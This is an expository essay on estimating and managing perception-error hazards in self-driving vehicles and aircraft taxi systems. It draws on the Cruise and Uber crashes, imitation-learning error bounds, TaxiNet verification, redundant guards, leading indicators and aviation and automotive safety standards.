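Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, met a much rarer situation in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, but struck her at 18.6 miles an hour and ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calculates from the investigators' timeline that the car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

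In an analysis published by Cruise (2024), the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car would stop in the outermost lane instead of staying where it was. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. The detector had also lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the dragging, because the software chose its response in the same way for anything that was not a vehicle. Even perfect pedestrian recognition would therefore not have ruled out the dragging.

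Cruise probably would not have found the problem by counting accidents. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. At the estimated rates, a fleet would have had a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision.

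Data on pedestrian encounters would not have helped much either. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, of which five involved a collision and three an injury. These figures measure how often the cars failed to avoid somebody, but they give little information about how a car behaves when a person is underneath it, because that had hardly ever happened.

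Cruise could estimate the frequency once it knew what to look for. It spent about three weeks searching its driving records and simulating similar circumstances. This supports the statisticians' view that even a very unusual hazard has a rate, although the company could estimate it only to within a factor of ten. The estimate came too late to influence the design, because nobody had thought to make it before the crash.

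An analyst trying to list every sequence of events would probably not have thought of this one. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The remark suggests they would have rated it as unlikely if somebody had raised it beforehand. But they were speaking after the crash, so it does not show that anyone had considered the danger during development and dismissed it.

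STPA analysts could list the unsafe control action as driving off while a person is under the car, without having to imagine how the person got there. That one entry would cover a crash like this one, a cyclist who falls in front of the car, and any other accident that leaves someone underneath. Koopman similarly recommends that a car's software locate everyone nearby, including anyone who may be underneath, before the car moves.

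STPA would therefore have had a good chance of revealing the hazard. It is less certain that Cruise would have changed the design. The company had already programmed its cars to stay still after some kinds of collision, so its engineers knew that moving could be wrong. They would have needed to ask what happens if the software misjudges the kind of collision, and accept that the car should wait for a remote assistant whenever there was doubt. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have made them reluctant to let the cars wait.

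## From a wrong output to a hazard

The Cruise detector's failure to keep track of the woman as a pedestrian did not contribute to the dragging. The hazard-rate formula accounts for such harmless errors through *q*(*c*), the chance that an error leads to the hazard. Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the city vehicle's hazard rate as much as using a detector that misses a tenth as many people.

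If Leveson is right that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, two vehicles with the same detector could have very different hazard rates, and a better detector would not always make a vehicle safer.

### Harmless errors and dangerous correct outputs

Standard scores for detectors count every error. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, separate benign errors from hazardous ones. Missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, for example, while missing a distant one may be harmless. They describe a hazardous error in two parts: a driving scenario in which some action by the car would cause a crash, and a sequence of errors that would lead to that action. In one of their scenarios, a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic may turn too early if its detector misses an oncoming vehicle in several images.

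Some kinds of error are much more dangerous than others. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates failure rates for automated vehicles from recordings of traffic on German highways. In that traffic, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and caused persistent emergency braking. Errors in measuring speed and distance were negligible compared with missed objects. These results are specific to highways.

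A crash can also follow a correct output. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, connected Apollo, an open-source driving program, to a traffic simulator. Apollo received a list of nearby objects, with errors chosen by the researchers, instead of processing camera images. In one test, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and the researchers varied the error in the pedestrian's position. Varying the error made no difference to safety, because Apollo failed even with little or no error. A better detector would not have helped Apollo, or the Waymo cars that detected deep water and failed to stop.

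Salay and colleagues calculate an upper limit on crashes in each scenario by multiplying three factors: how often the scenario occurs, how often the dangerous sequence of errors occurs in it, and how often that sequence ends in a crash. These correspond roughly to exposure, *e* and *q* in the hazard-rate formula. Engineers can estimate the last factor by simulating the scenario many times with errors inserted at random and counting the crashes.

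Engineers can also set the last factor, *q*, to 1, as Salay and colleagues do in their case study. This assumes that every dangerous sequence of errors ends in a crash, much as STPA assumes a worst-case environment. With *q* at 1 instead of 0.1, the city vehicle's calculated hazard rate rises to one in about 220 hours. The calculation then can't underestimate *q*, but it covers only crashes caused by perception errors, so it would leave out Apollo's failure with the standing pedestrian.

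### Five missed images in a row

In the formula, failing to detect the pedestrian during a whole approach is one error, but engineers usually test a detector one image at a time. A miss in a single image seldom matters, because most vehicles have a tracker, a program that links detections over time and retains objects for a while. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. The moving car's tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

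Suppose the city vehicle fails to brake in time if its detector misses the pedestrian in five particular images in a row, and the detector misses 5% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 in 10 million. If the misses are fully dependent, so that whoever is missed once is missed every time, the chance is 5%, which is 160,000 times higher. Most real cases lie between these extremes. If *r* is the probability that one miss follows another, the chance of five in a row is 0.05 × *r*<sup>4</sup>:

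| Chance that the next image is also a miss | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.00003% |
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 2% |
| 100% (fully dependent) | 5% |

The detector has the same error rate in every row. Engineers who test it on unrelated images can't tell which row applies, so they need recordings of whole approaches.

The right row can depend on what causes the errors. Salay and colleagues discuss errors in locating an oncoming car, which can lead to a wrong estimate of its speed. If rain causes the errors, they consider it reasonable to treat them as independent. If the car's reflective surface causes them, the errors persist from image to image because the surface does not change. They therefore calculate the chance of a dangerous sequence separately for each condition. An engineer who knew the error rate for reflective cars accurately but assumed independence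 throughout could still badly underestimate the danger from those cars.

Piazzoni and colleagues tested how much the timing of errors matters. Their simulated car followed another vehicle along a straight road until both reached a red light. The researchers randomly removed the vehicle ahead from Apollo's list of objects, and separately varied how often it was missing and how long it stayed missing. They ran each experiment at least 30 times.

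The share of runs without a collision rose as detection became more frequent, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect. Apollo could avoid a collision even when it seldom received the vehicle's position, as long as each gap was short. A detector that misses every fourth image and one that fails for 2.5 seconds in every 10 both have a detection rate of 75%. At 10 metres per second, the car with the second detector travels 25 metres without information about the vehicle ahead.

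Short interruptions were more dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. Apollo received the pedestrian's position in every image, but the tracker sometimes treated the person as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed. It then failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross its path, and did not brake. The speed estimate matters here because a pedestrian at the side of the road becomes an obstacle only by moving, whereas a vehicle directly ahead is already in the way. The same kind of error can therefore have a low *q* in one context and a high *q* in another.

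These experiments partly support Leveson's view. Two detectors with the same error rate can differ greatly in safety, and above a certain point more frequent detection brought no benefit. Below that point, though, a more reliable detector did prevent collisions. The number of errors therefore still matters, even though interactions determine how much each error affects safety.

### Errors that change the next input

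Conditions outside the vehicle, such as rain, can cause one error after another, but so can the controller's own actions. A car that steers slightly too far left takes its next image from a slightly different place. If the training data contain few images from there, the model is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

The effect is easiest to analyse in imitation learning, in which engineers record an expert doing a task and train a model to copy the expert's actions. Suppose the task has *T* steps, and the model chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the model would make *T*ε mistakes on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a much weaker guarantee, in which the cost of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps:

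extra cost ≤ *T*<sup>2</sup>ε,

where each step costs at most 1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. After its first mistake, the model may be in a situation the expert never met. The error rate ε does not cover such situations, so the model could be wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. The probability of a first mistake is at most ε at each of the *T* steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most *T* × ε × *T*.

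They also show that the bound is tight, meaning that for some tasks the cost grows this fast. In an example by Kääriäinen, a model predicts a sequence one output at a time, using its previous output as input. The formula for the average number of mistakes is the same as for a task in which a wrong output stays wrong until a second error reverses it. With ε at 0.001 and 100 steps, the model makes about 4.7 mistakes on average. The bound is 10, while multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives only 0.1.

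The extra cost grows more slowly if mistakes are easy to correct. Let *u* be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most *uT*ε, provided that ε is the error rate in the situations the model itself gets into. If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. To measure and reduce errors in those situations, they let the model act, ask the expert what it should have done in each situation, and train it again on all the answers. This method outperformed earlier ones in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

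Later research found that the problem can be milder or much worse, depending on the kind of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra for models that choose between separate options, such as words. If engineers train such a model with the log-loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the expert's choice, its performance may not fall at all as the task gets longer. The earlier bound still holds, because it covers any model with error rate ε, however engineers trained it.

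Simchowitz and colleagues prove a much more pessimistic result for actions that can take any value in a range, such as steering angles and motor forces. Even in stable systems, where the effect of a small disturbance dies away by itself, some tasks make the error in use exponentially larger than the error on the expert's data as the number of steps grows. An error that grew by 10% a step, for example, would be about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. The result applies to controllers whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and have either no randomness or the same randomness in every situation.

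The proof uses two systems that the model cannot distinguish using the expert's data. The expert's way of controlling each system would make the other unstable. A controller that copies the expert closely must therefore destabilise one of the two, and small errors then grow at every step. A controller that did nothing would keep both stable but would copy the expert poorly. In the paper's simulation of such a system, doing nothing or acting at random produced larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, and both eventually did better than every learned controller.

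The researchers designed this task to be hard, and few real tasks are likely to be as unfavourable. Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways to avoid the exponential growth. A controller can commit to several actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking, or choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on the situation. Engineers can collect more varied demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines chunking and more varied data in detail. If the system itself may be unstable, however, no method that learns only from observing the expert can rule out exponential growth.

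These results affect how engineers should measure *e*(*c*) as well as *q*(*c*). Recordings of careful human drivers contain few images of a pedestrian three metres ahead during an emergency stop. A detector could have a low error rate on such recordings and a high one in the seconds after it detects somebody late. Its first error would then make the next more likely, and using the rate from the recordings in the formula would understate the danger. To find the rate that applies in use, engineers have to test the detector while it controls a vehicle, at least in simulation.

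### From a confusion matrix to an aircraft's path

The best attempt to calculate how often a learned component's errors become hazards concerns Boeing's experimental system for steering an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line, and a conventional controller steers using these estimates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the probability that the aircraft will go more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

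They began by dividing the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three. They then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it gave each answer for each true value. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. The one for heading was:

| True heading | Output: straight | Output: left | Output: right | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
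| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Overall, the network was right about heading in 70% of images and about position in 62%. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with random draws from these shares. If the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, for instance, the model outputs "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. They combined this with the controller's rules and a simple description of how the aircraft moves to form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. PRISM, a program for analysing such models, then calculated the probability of crossing either limit within a given number of steps.

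The published probabilities let readers follow an error through the system. An aircraft that starts on the line and points straight ahead should continue straight. The network estimates both position and heading correctly 57% of the time. In about 5% of cases, its errors cancel out, as when it estimates that the aircraft is right of the line but pointing left, and the aircraft still goes straight. The aircraft mistakenly turns right in 27% of cases and left in 12%.

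One mistaken turn does not cross a limit in this model. After a mistaken right turn, the controller turns right again with a probability of about 3.7%, and this second turn takes the heading past 35 degrees. The chance of crossing a limit within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%, although the network makes at least one error 43% of the time at the first step. The chance rises to about 5% within four steps and 17% within ten, because the controller has more opportunities to make two mistakes in the same direction.

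This analysis gives engineers an estimate of how often errors combine into a hazard, which neither the confusion matrix nor a list of unsafe control actions provides. It also supports using more accurate components. When Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejected images likely to cause errors, the network was more accurate on the remaining images and the aircraft was less likely to cross a limit.

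For this estimate, the researchers assume that the distribution of images stays fixed and that their test images are independent draws from it. They model errors in position and heading separately, although they note that engineers could count the two together. Their model of the aircraft's movement is coarse, with only three possible headings. To allow for the limited number of images, they calculated ranges for the probabilities as well as single values, but the software could handle only a very short run of steps within two hours.

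The most doubtful assumption is that errors at different steps are independent. Two images taken moments apart on the same taxiway show the same markings in the same light. If something on the taxiway caused the first mistaken right turn and made a second one follow half the time instead of 3.7% of the time, the chance of crossing the heading limit within two steps would be about 13% instead of 1%. The network's average error rate would be unchanged.

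Darkness has this kind of lasting effect. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate confusion matrices for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. For images from an aircraft on the line and pointing straight ahead, the network was right 964 times in bright conditions and wrongly reported one particular heading error 44 times. In dark conditions it was right 499 times and made the same mistake 621 times. With a single matrix for both conditions, the analysis would treat the light as if it could change at random at each step. With separate matrices, engineers can analyse a whole taxi in the dark, although the analysis would still treat errors from other lasting causes as independent.

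A fitted model of this kind can make a system look safer than it is. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) criticises a similar method, in which the confusion matrix varies with distance, because the fitted model may be more favourable than the real system. An unsafe system could then pass the analysis.

Engineers can avoid the matrix by running the network itself in a simulated loop. *SAVER* (2024) started a simulated aircraft 5 metres from the line, pointing 10 degrees away from it, and added random noise to the images. The researchers could not establish that the aircraft had at least a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres. In such a test, the aircraft's movements determine the images it receives, so the test includes the effects of earlier errors. But the engineers still have to decide what noise to add and whether it should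 persist from one image to the next.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and continued to track her until it hit her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in those seconds:

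| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and other | Changes between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
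| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but this error alone did not have to be dangerous, because a car that brakes for a bicycle crossing its path also avoids the person pushing it. The danger arose because, each time the classification changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. A newly reclassified object had no measured direction, so the software predicted that it would stay still or travel along its lane like normal traffic. The repeated changes prevented the software from recognising that she was moving steadily across the road.

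The car had enough time to stop. It was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and could have stopped within its normal braking limits in roughly 40 metres, the distance it covered in two seconds. An engineer who checked only whether the sensors had found an object would have recorded a success throughout the approach. Counting wrong classifications would have revealed a long series of errors, but an engineer who didn't know about the discarded history would have had no reason to think them especially dangerous.

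Another part of the design removed the remaining chance to brake. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the danger or the human operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the force of impact. The car instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The delay meant to guard against false alarms had therefore raised *q* for failures to recognise a real danger in time.

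The NTSB also found that the design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians. This is a missing requirement of the kind Leveson describes, and a more accurate classifier might not have made up for it. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had classified the person correctly for long enough to measure their movement.

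Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. It also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not show how much each change contributed.

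The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works.

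A detector that makes fewer errors gives its operator fewer reasons to watch the road, so the errors that remain may be more likely to cause harm. This is a problem for any calculation that treats *e* and *q* as independent. If engineers halve *e*(*c*) but *q*(*c*) rises from 0.1 to 0.2 as a result, the hazard rate stays the same.

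## Handling the errors that training leaves behind

The city vehicle's detector will still miss some pedestrians, however much data a company uses to train it. Engineers have to decide how to protect people when the detector misses someone, and they can make some of these decisions without knowing how often that happens.

### Safeguards that need no error rate

Suppose the vehicle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, but only 9 metres from 30. If the detector first recognises a pedestrian 15 metres away, the slower vehicle stops with 6 metres to spare, while the faster one hits the person at about 32 kilometres an hour. This is a good reason for a lower speed limit whether late detections happen every day or once a year.

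Systems-theoretic engineers prefer to handle hazards by constraining the system so that an error does less harm or none. Barriers along the whole route would make the detector's misses harmless, and narrowing the operational design domain, for example to daytime service, would avoid the misses that happen at night.

The National Academies add that a vehicle should slow down when it is uncertain. If the vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, driving closer at a lower speed may give it a good enough view. But this works only if the system registers its uncertainty. A detector that confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow won't trigger the slowdown, and a novelty detector may miss the mistake too.

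Every constraint makes the service less useful in some way. A lower speed limit makes journeys longer, and a daytime-only service is no use to people who work late. The limit of 30 kilometres an hour also fails to protect a pedestrian whom the detector first recognises at 8 metres. To judge whether 30 is low enough, or whether 40 would do, engineers need to know how often the detector recognises people that late. They can therefore begin improving the design without an error rate, but will have trouble deciding when it is good enough.

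### A radar guard and a camera guard

Where vehicles and pedestrians share the road, engineers can add a guard. One option is a radar guard with a simple hand-written rule to brake for any object ahead that is closer than the stopping distance. Another is a camera guard, a second learned detector with its own camera.

The table compares them using invented failure rates and the mix of contexts from the original braking example. Each guard's failure rate is the share of pedestrians for whom it fails to brake in time.

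| Context | Detector's misses per million encounters | Radar guard's failure rate | Misses left with radar guard | Camera guard's failure rate | Misses left with camera guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 1% | 9 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Night | 900 | 1% | 9 | 2% | 18 |
| Rainy night | 500 | 10% | 50 | 20% | 100 |
| Total | 2,300 | | 68 | | 120 |

The camera guard leaves more people unprotected than the radar guard because it is weakest in the same conditions as the detector. In a separate test with the same mix of encounters, however, it would fail for only 0.56% of pedestrians, compared with 1.09% for the radar guard. An engineer who multiplied the detector's average miss rate by each guard's average failure rate would expect 13 misses per million encounters with the camera guard and 25 with the radar guard, and would wrongly choose the camera guard.

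Suppose *q* is again 0.1, but is now the chance of a hazard after both the detector and the guard have failed. The vehicle then has a hazard about every 74,000 hours with the radar guard, every 42,000 with the camera guard, and every 2,200 without a guard.

These figures assume that the detector and guard fail independently within each context, but a gap in the training data can affect both. Suppose, as before, that one encounter in 1,000 is with a crouching person whom the detector never recognises. If the company trained the camera guard on the same street scenes, it will probably miss the person too. The vehicle would then have a hazard about every 4,500 hours instead of every 42,000. With a radar guard that fails for one crouching person in ten, the time between hazards would fall only from 74,000 hours to about 30,000.

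Leveson and Thomas warn that engineers often wrongly assume that backups fail independently. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had redundant parts that shared a cause of failure. Many years before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch, engineers had disproved the assumption that its O-ring seals were independent, but nobody had recorded this in the relevant NASA database.

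A guard without machine learning can also fail, so its error rate matters too. If the detector missed everybody, the radar guard would have to stop the vehicle for every pedestrian, and a hazard would occur about every 460 hours, which is more often than with the detector alone. The radar guard therefore makes the detector's errors about 34 times less dangerous, but it can't make them irrelevant as barriers would.

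Safeguards can also create hazards. Leveson and Thomas give an example from TCAS, the collision-warning system on airliners. Its instructions to climb or descend could distract pilots during takeoff, so the designers let pilots turn them off. That created a new danger, because a pilot might also turn them off at other times.

The radar guard adds a new danger because it can brake hard on a clear road. If this happens once in 50 hours, the vehicle makes about 45 needless hard stops for every hazard the guard prevents. Making the radar less sensitive would reduce needless stops, but the guard would also miss more pedestrians. STPA analysts would list both unsafe control actions, but engineers can't choose the sensitivity without knowing how often each would occur.

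### Choosing a tolerable rate

Measurements cannot determine whether one hazard in 74,000 hours is acceptable. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, lists choosing a socially acceptable risk as a step in traditional safety engineering, and gives the example of one death in 100 million hours of freeway driving.

Suppose one in 100 of the city vehicle's hazards kills somebody. With the radar guard, the vehicle then causes about one death in 7.4 million hours by failing to detect a pedestrian. This is about 14 times the rate in Dietterich's example, but about half the rate for human drivers. RAND used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is about one death in 3.7 million hours at 25 miles an hour. Whether the vehicle is safe enough therefore depends on which rate is the standard. The comparison with human drivers favours the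 vehicle, because the national rate includes every kind of fatal crash and the vehicle's rate includes only deaths from undetected pedestrians.

Leveson's warning about low figures also applies to targets, since a team may stop work once it meets its target, even if a cheap improvement is still available. British safety law partly avoids this problem by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. But a company that puts a vehicle on the road accepts whatever error rate the vehicle has, even if the company never names an acceptable rate.

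### Error rates as assumptions to check

Leveson and Thomas already offer a way to use numbers that may turn out to be wrong. They recommend leading indicators, which are signs of rising risk that engineers can detect before an accident. Engineers derive these indicators from the assumptions behind a design, because a safeguard may stop working when an assumption it depends on stops being true. For each indicator, engineers should document the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false.

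One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is the TCAS designers' figure for maximum traffic density. The designers did not have to prove that traffic would never exceed this figure, but somebody has to notice if it does. Leveson and Thomas also recommend choosing signposts, events that should trigger a check.

Engineers can treat a measured error rate in the same way. For the city vehicle with the radar guard, the most important rate to check is the one for rainy nights, which account for 50 of the 68 remaining misses. The TCAS column follows Leveson and Thomas, except for the method of checking, which is only a suggestion:

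| | TCAS | City vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Traffic will not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile | The detector misses no more than 5% of pedestrians on rainy nights |
| How to check it | Count the aircraft in the busiest airspace | Review recordings of 500 rainy-night encounters and count the misses |
| When to check it | At signposts, such as a reduction in the required distance between aircraft | After every 500 such encounters, and at signposts such as new software or a new district |
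| What to do if it is false | Re-evaluate the safety parameters | Stop driving on rainy nights, find the cause and recalculate the hazard rate |

The engineers must also decide how many misses should trigger the response. They should expect about 25 misses in 500 encounters if the rate is still 5%, and about 50 if it has doubled. If they respond to 36 or more, they will stop the service needlessly about 2% of the time and overlook a doubling about 1% of the time. A hundred vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would have 500 rainy-night encounters in about 25 days of average weather. That is too slow after a software update, so the company might keep safety drivers in the vehicles until it has enough recordings.

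The radar guard can make the check easier. Whenever it brakes for somebody the detector has missed, the vehicle records the miss, although reviewers still have to separate these stops from false alarms. The records leave out anyone both devices missed, which is 68 of the detector's 2,300 misses per million encounters with the radar guard, and about 1,100 of 3,300 with the camera guard and the crouching pedestrians. A guard with different weaknesses from the detector therefore provides both better protection and a better estimate of the error rate.

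Both sides should be able to accept this use of an error rate. It gives engineers no reason to remove a hazard from the list or a safeguard from the vehicle, the outcome Leveson and Thomas want to prevent. It also gives statisticians a regular test of whether their estimate still holds.

The two sides may still disagree about how to respond to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas hold that any occurrence should trigger a complete review of the safety engineering process, even if nobody is hurt, because hazards should not occur in a properly designed system. But a fleet of 1,000 city vehicles with radar guards, each driving ten hours a day, would have a hazard about once a week. Engineers should investigate every one, since it might have a new cause, but a complete review every week is impractical. They could instead hold one when there are far more hazards than expected. In four weeks, they should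 expect about four, and nine or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time. They need an estimated hazard rate to set this threshold.

Assumptions about people need checking too. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The designers of TCAS, the aircraft's collision avoidance system, had assumed that pilots would follow it if an air traffic controller gave them a conflicting instruction, and that airlines would train them to do so. Leveson and Thomas write that the airline involved had not provided this training for a long time, and apparently nobody was making sure it did. The control centre was also supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not done so at night.

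Leveson and Thomas therefore want somebody responsible for each check, possibly in an independent organisation. They also want the response planned in advance, because people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with their other goals. A company that waits until the 36th miss to decide whether to give up its income from rainy nights will be tempted to dispute the count. If the cause turns out to be a flaw in the design, the company also needs engineers who can change it. Dietterich recommends keeping the design process "on standby" after release.

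### How adapted hazard analyses use numbers

Several research groups have adapted hazard analysis to learned components, mostly to find more causes of error rather than calculate how often errors occur. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with such components. Most of the papers examined only the system in operation, and none looked inside the model.

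Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA to fill both gaps. It adds the model's development to the control structure, so that a developer's decisions count as control actions. It also represents the neural network's layers. They applied it to an emergency-braking system that learns by trial and error in simulation, where a reward function scores its behaviour. One unsafe control action is a developer writing an incomplete reward function. Inside the network, a layer may extract too little information from its input because its settings are too coarse.

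DeepSTPA does not assign probabilities. Qi and colleagues rate its identification of hazards as "comprehensive" and that of ordinary STPA as "partial", and they acknowledge that DeepSTPA takes more time. Because they are rating their own method, these labels are weak evidence that it finds more of the hazards that matter. The recommended remedies include more varied training data. Engineers would have to measure the error rate before and after applying such a remedy to find out whether it works.

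HILLS is a related method based on the hazard and operability study, the kind of analysis Dong and colleagues began with. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues apply it to an underwater vehicle at the levels of the whole system, the model's development and the model's internal layers. Some safeguards, such as a second guidance system that uses sound or a rule to keep the maximum safe distance when uncertain, need no error rate. But one safeguard against mislabelled training images is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X", and the method gives no value for X.

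HILLS also includes a sketch of a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects with probabilities. The probabilities are only illustrative, and experts would have to provide real ones. Qi and colleagues call the practical use of such networks an open challenge.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI systems, including one that predicts sepsis in premature babies. One of the hazards is a model that does not meet its performance requirements, for example for accuracy. Defining a hazard this way makes the analysis depend on numbers, because an analyst can't tell whether the hazard is present until somebody has set the requirements and measured the model.

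*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* shows how long a list of hazards can become when analysts have no measure of likelihood. The researchers used a language model to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 possible losses to 20 groups of people, and they merged an initial list of 1,159 hazards into 50. For each of the 50, they found 10 to 15 possible controls, some of which would make the hazard less likely or less likely to cause a loss. They did not calculate either probability, and they chose three hazards to explore further.

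The analysis was useful even without probabilities because it showed that the first monitoring plan had no way to ensure that an operator regularly looked at the dashboard or noticed problems. The revised plan added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month. Any company that uses error rates as leading indicators would need similar arrangements.

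### Numerical targets in standards

The main safety standards for self-driving vehicles do not set a maximum error rate for learned components. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a fault, such as those caused by a sensor's limitations, and includes STPA among its example methods. Manufacturers must set and justify their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and their own validation targets to show that they have met those criteria. Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 specifically for AI in road vehicles, manufacturers derive the safety requirements for an AI component from those for the vehicle.

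The National Academies explain that UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. A company that claims in its safety case that its detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 must justify the figure, but the standard sets no general pass mark for detectors. Under all three standards, the company that wants to sell the vehicle is the first to choose a tolerable error rate.

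Aviation regulators want quantitative evidence about learned components, but they also restrict where engineers may use them. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and American approaches. The European aviation regulator, EASA, asks applicants in its guidance to choose performance measures, test the model against them on independent data that reflect real operating conditions, and provide "quantifiable generalization bounds".

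Such limits on a model's error are often useless for large neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that applicants would typically combine theoretical analysis with extensive tests on varied data, and that a research project is under way to find practical ways to meet the requirement.

Aviation engineers grade software and equipment from A to E by how serious a failure could be, with A the most serious. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European regulator, EASA, will at first exclude learned components from grades A and B. This restriction applies however low a component's error rate is. It is close to the systems-theoretic approach, because it limits the harm an error can do instead of relying on errors being rare.

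The American regulator, the FAA, decides case by case and prefers to start with less critical uses. In one early project, the manufacturer Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The function had grade D because the pilot always makes the decision. Collins submitted test results for the network's accuracy and reliability and a description of its operating conditions, and agreed with the FAA on how such evidence could meet the existing rules. A notice from Britain's military regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends combining hazard analysis with requirements for performance and data.

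More detailed aviation rules are coming. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) still presented it as a proposed amendment at a conference in September 2026. ED-324, the industry's standard for developing aircraft systems with machine learning, is also a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it for publication on 31 December 2026.
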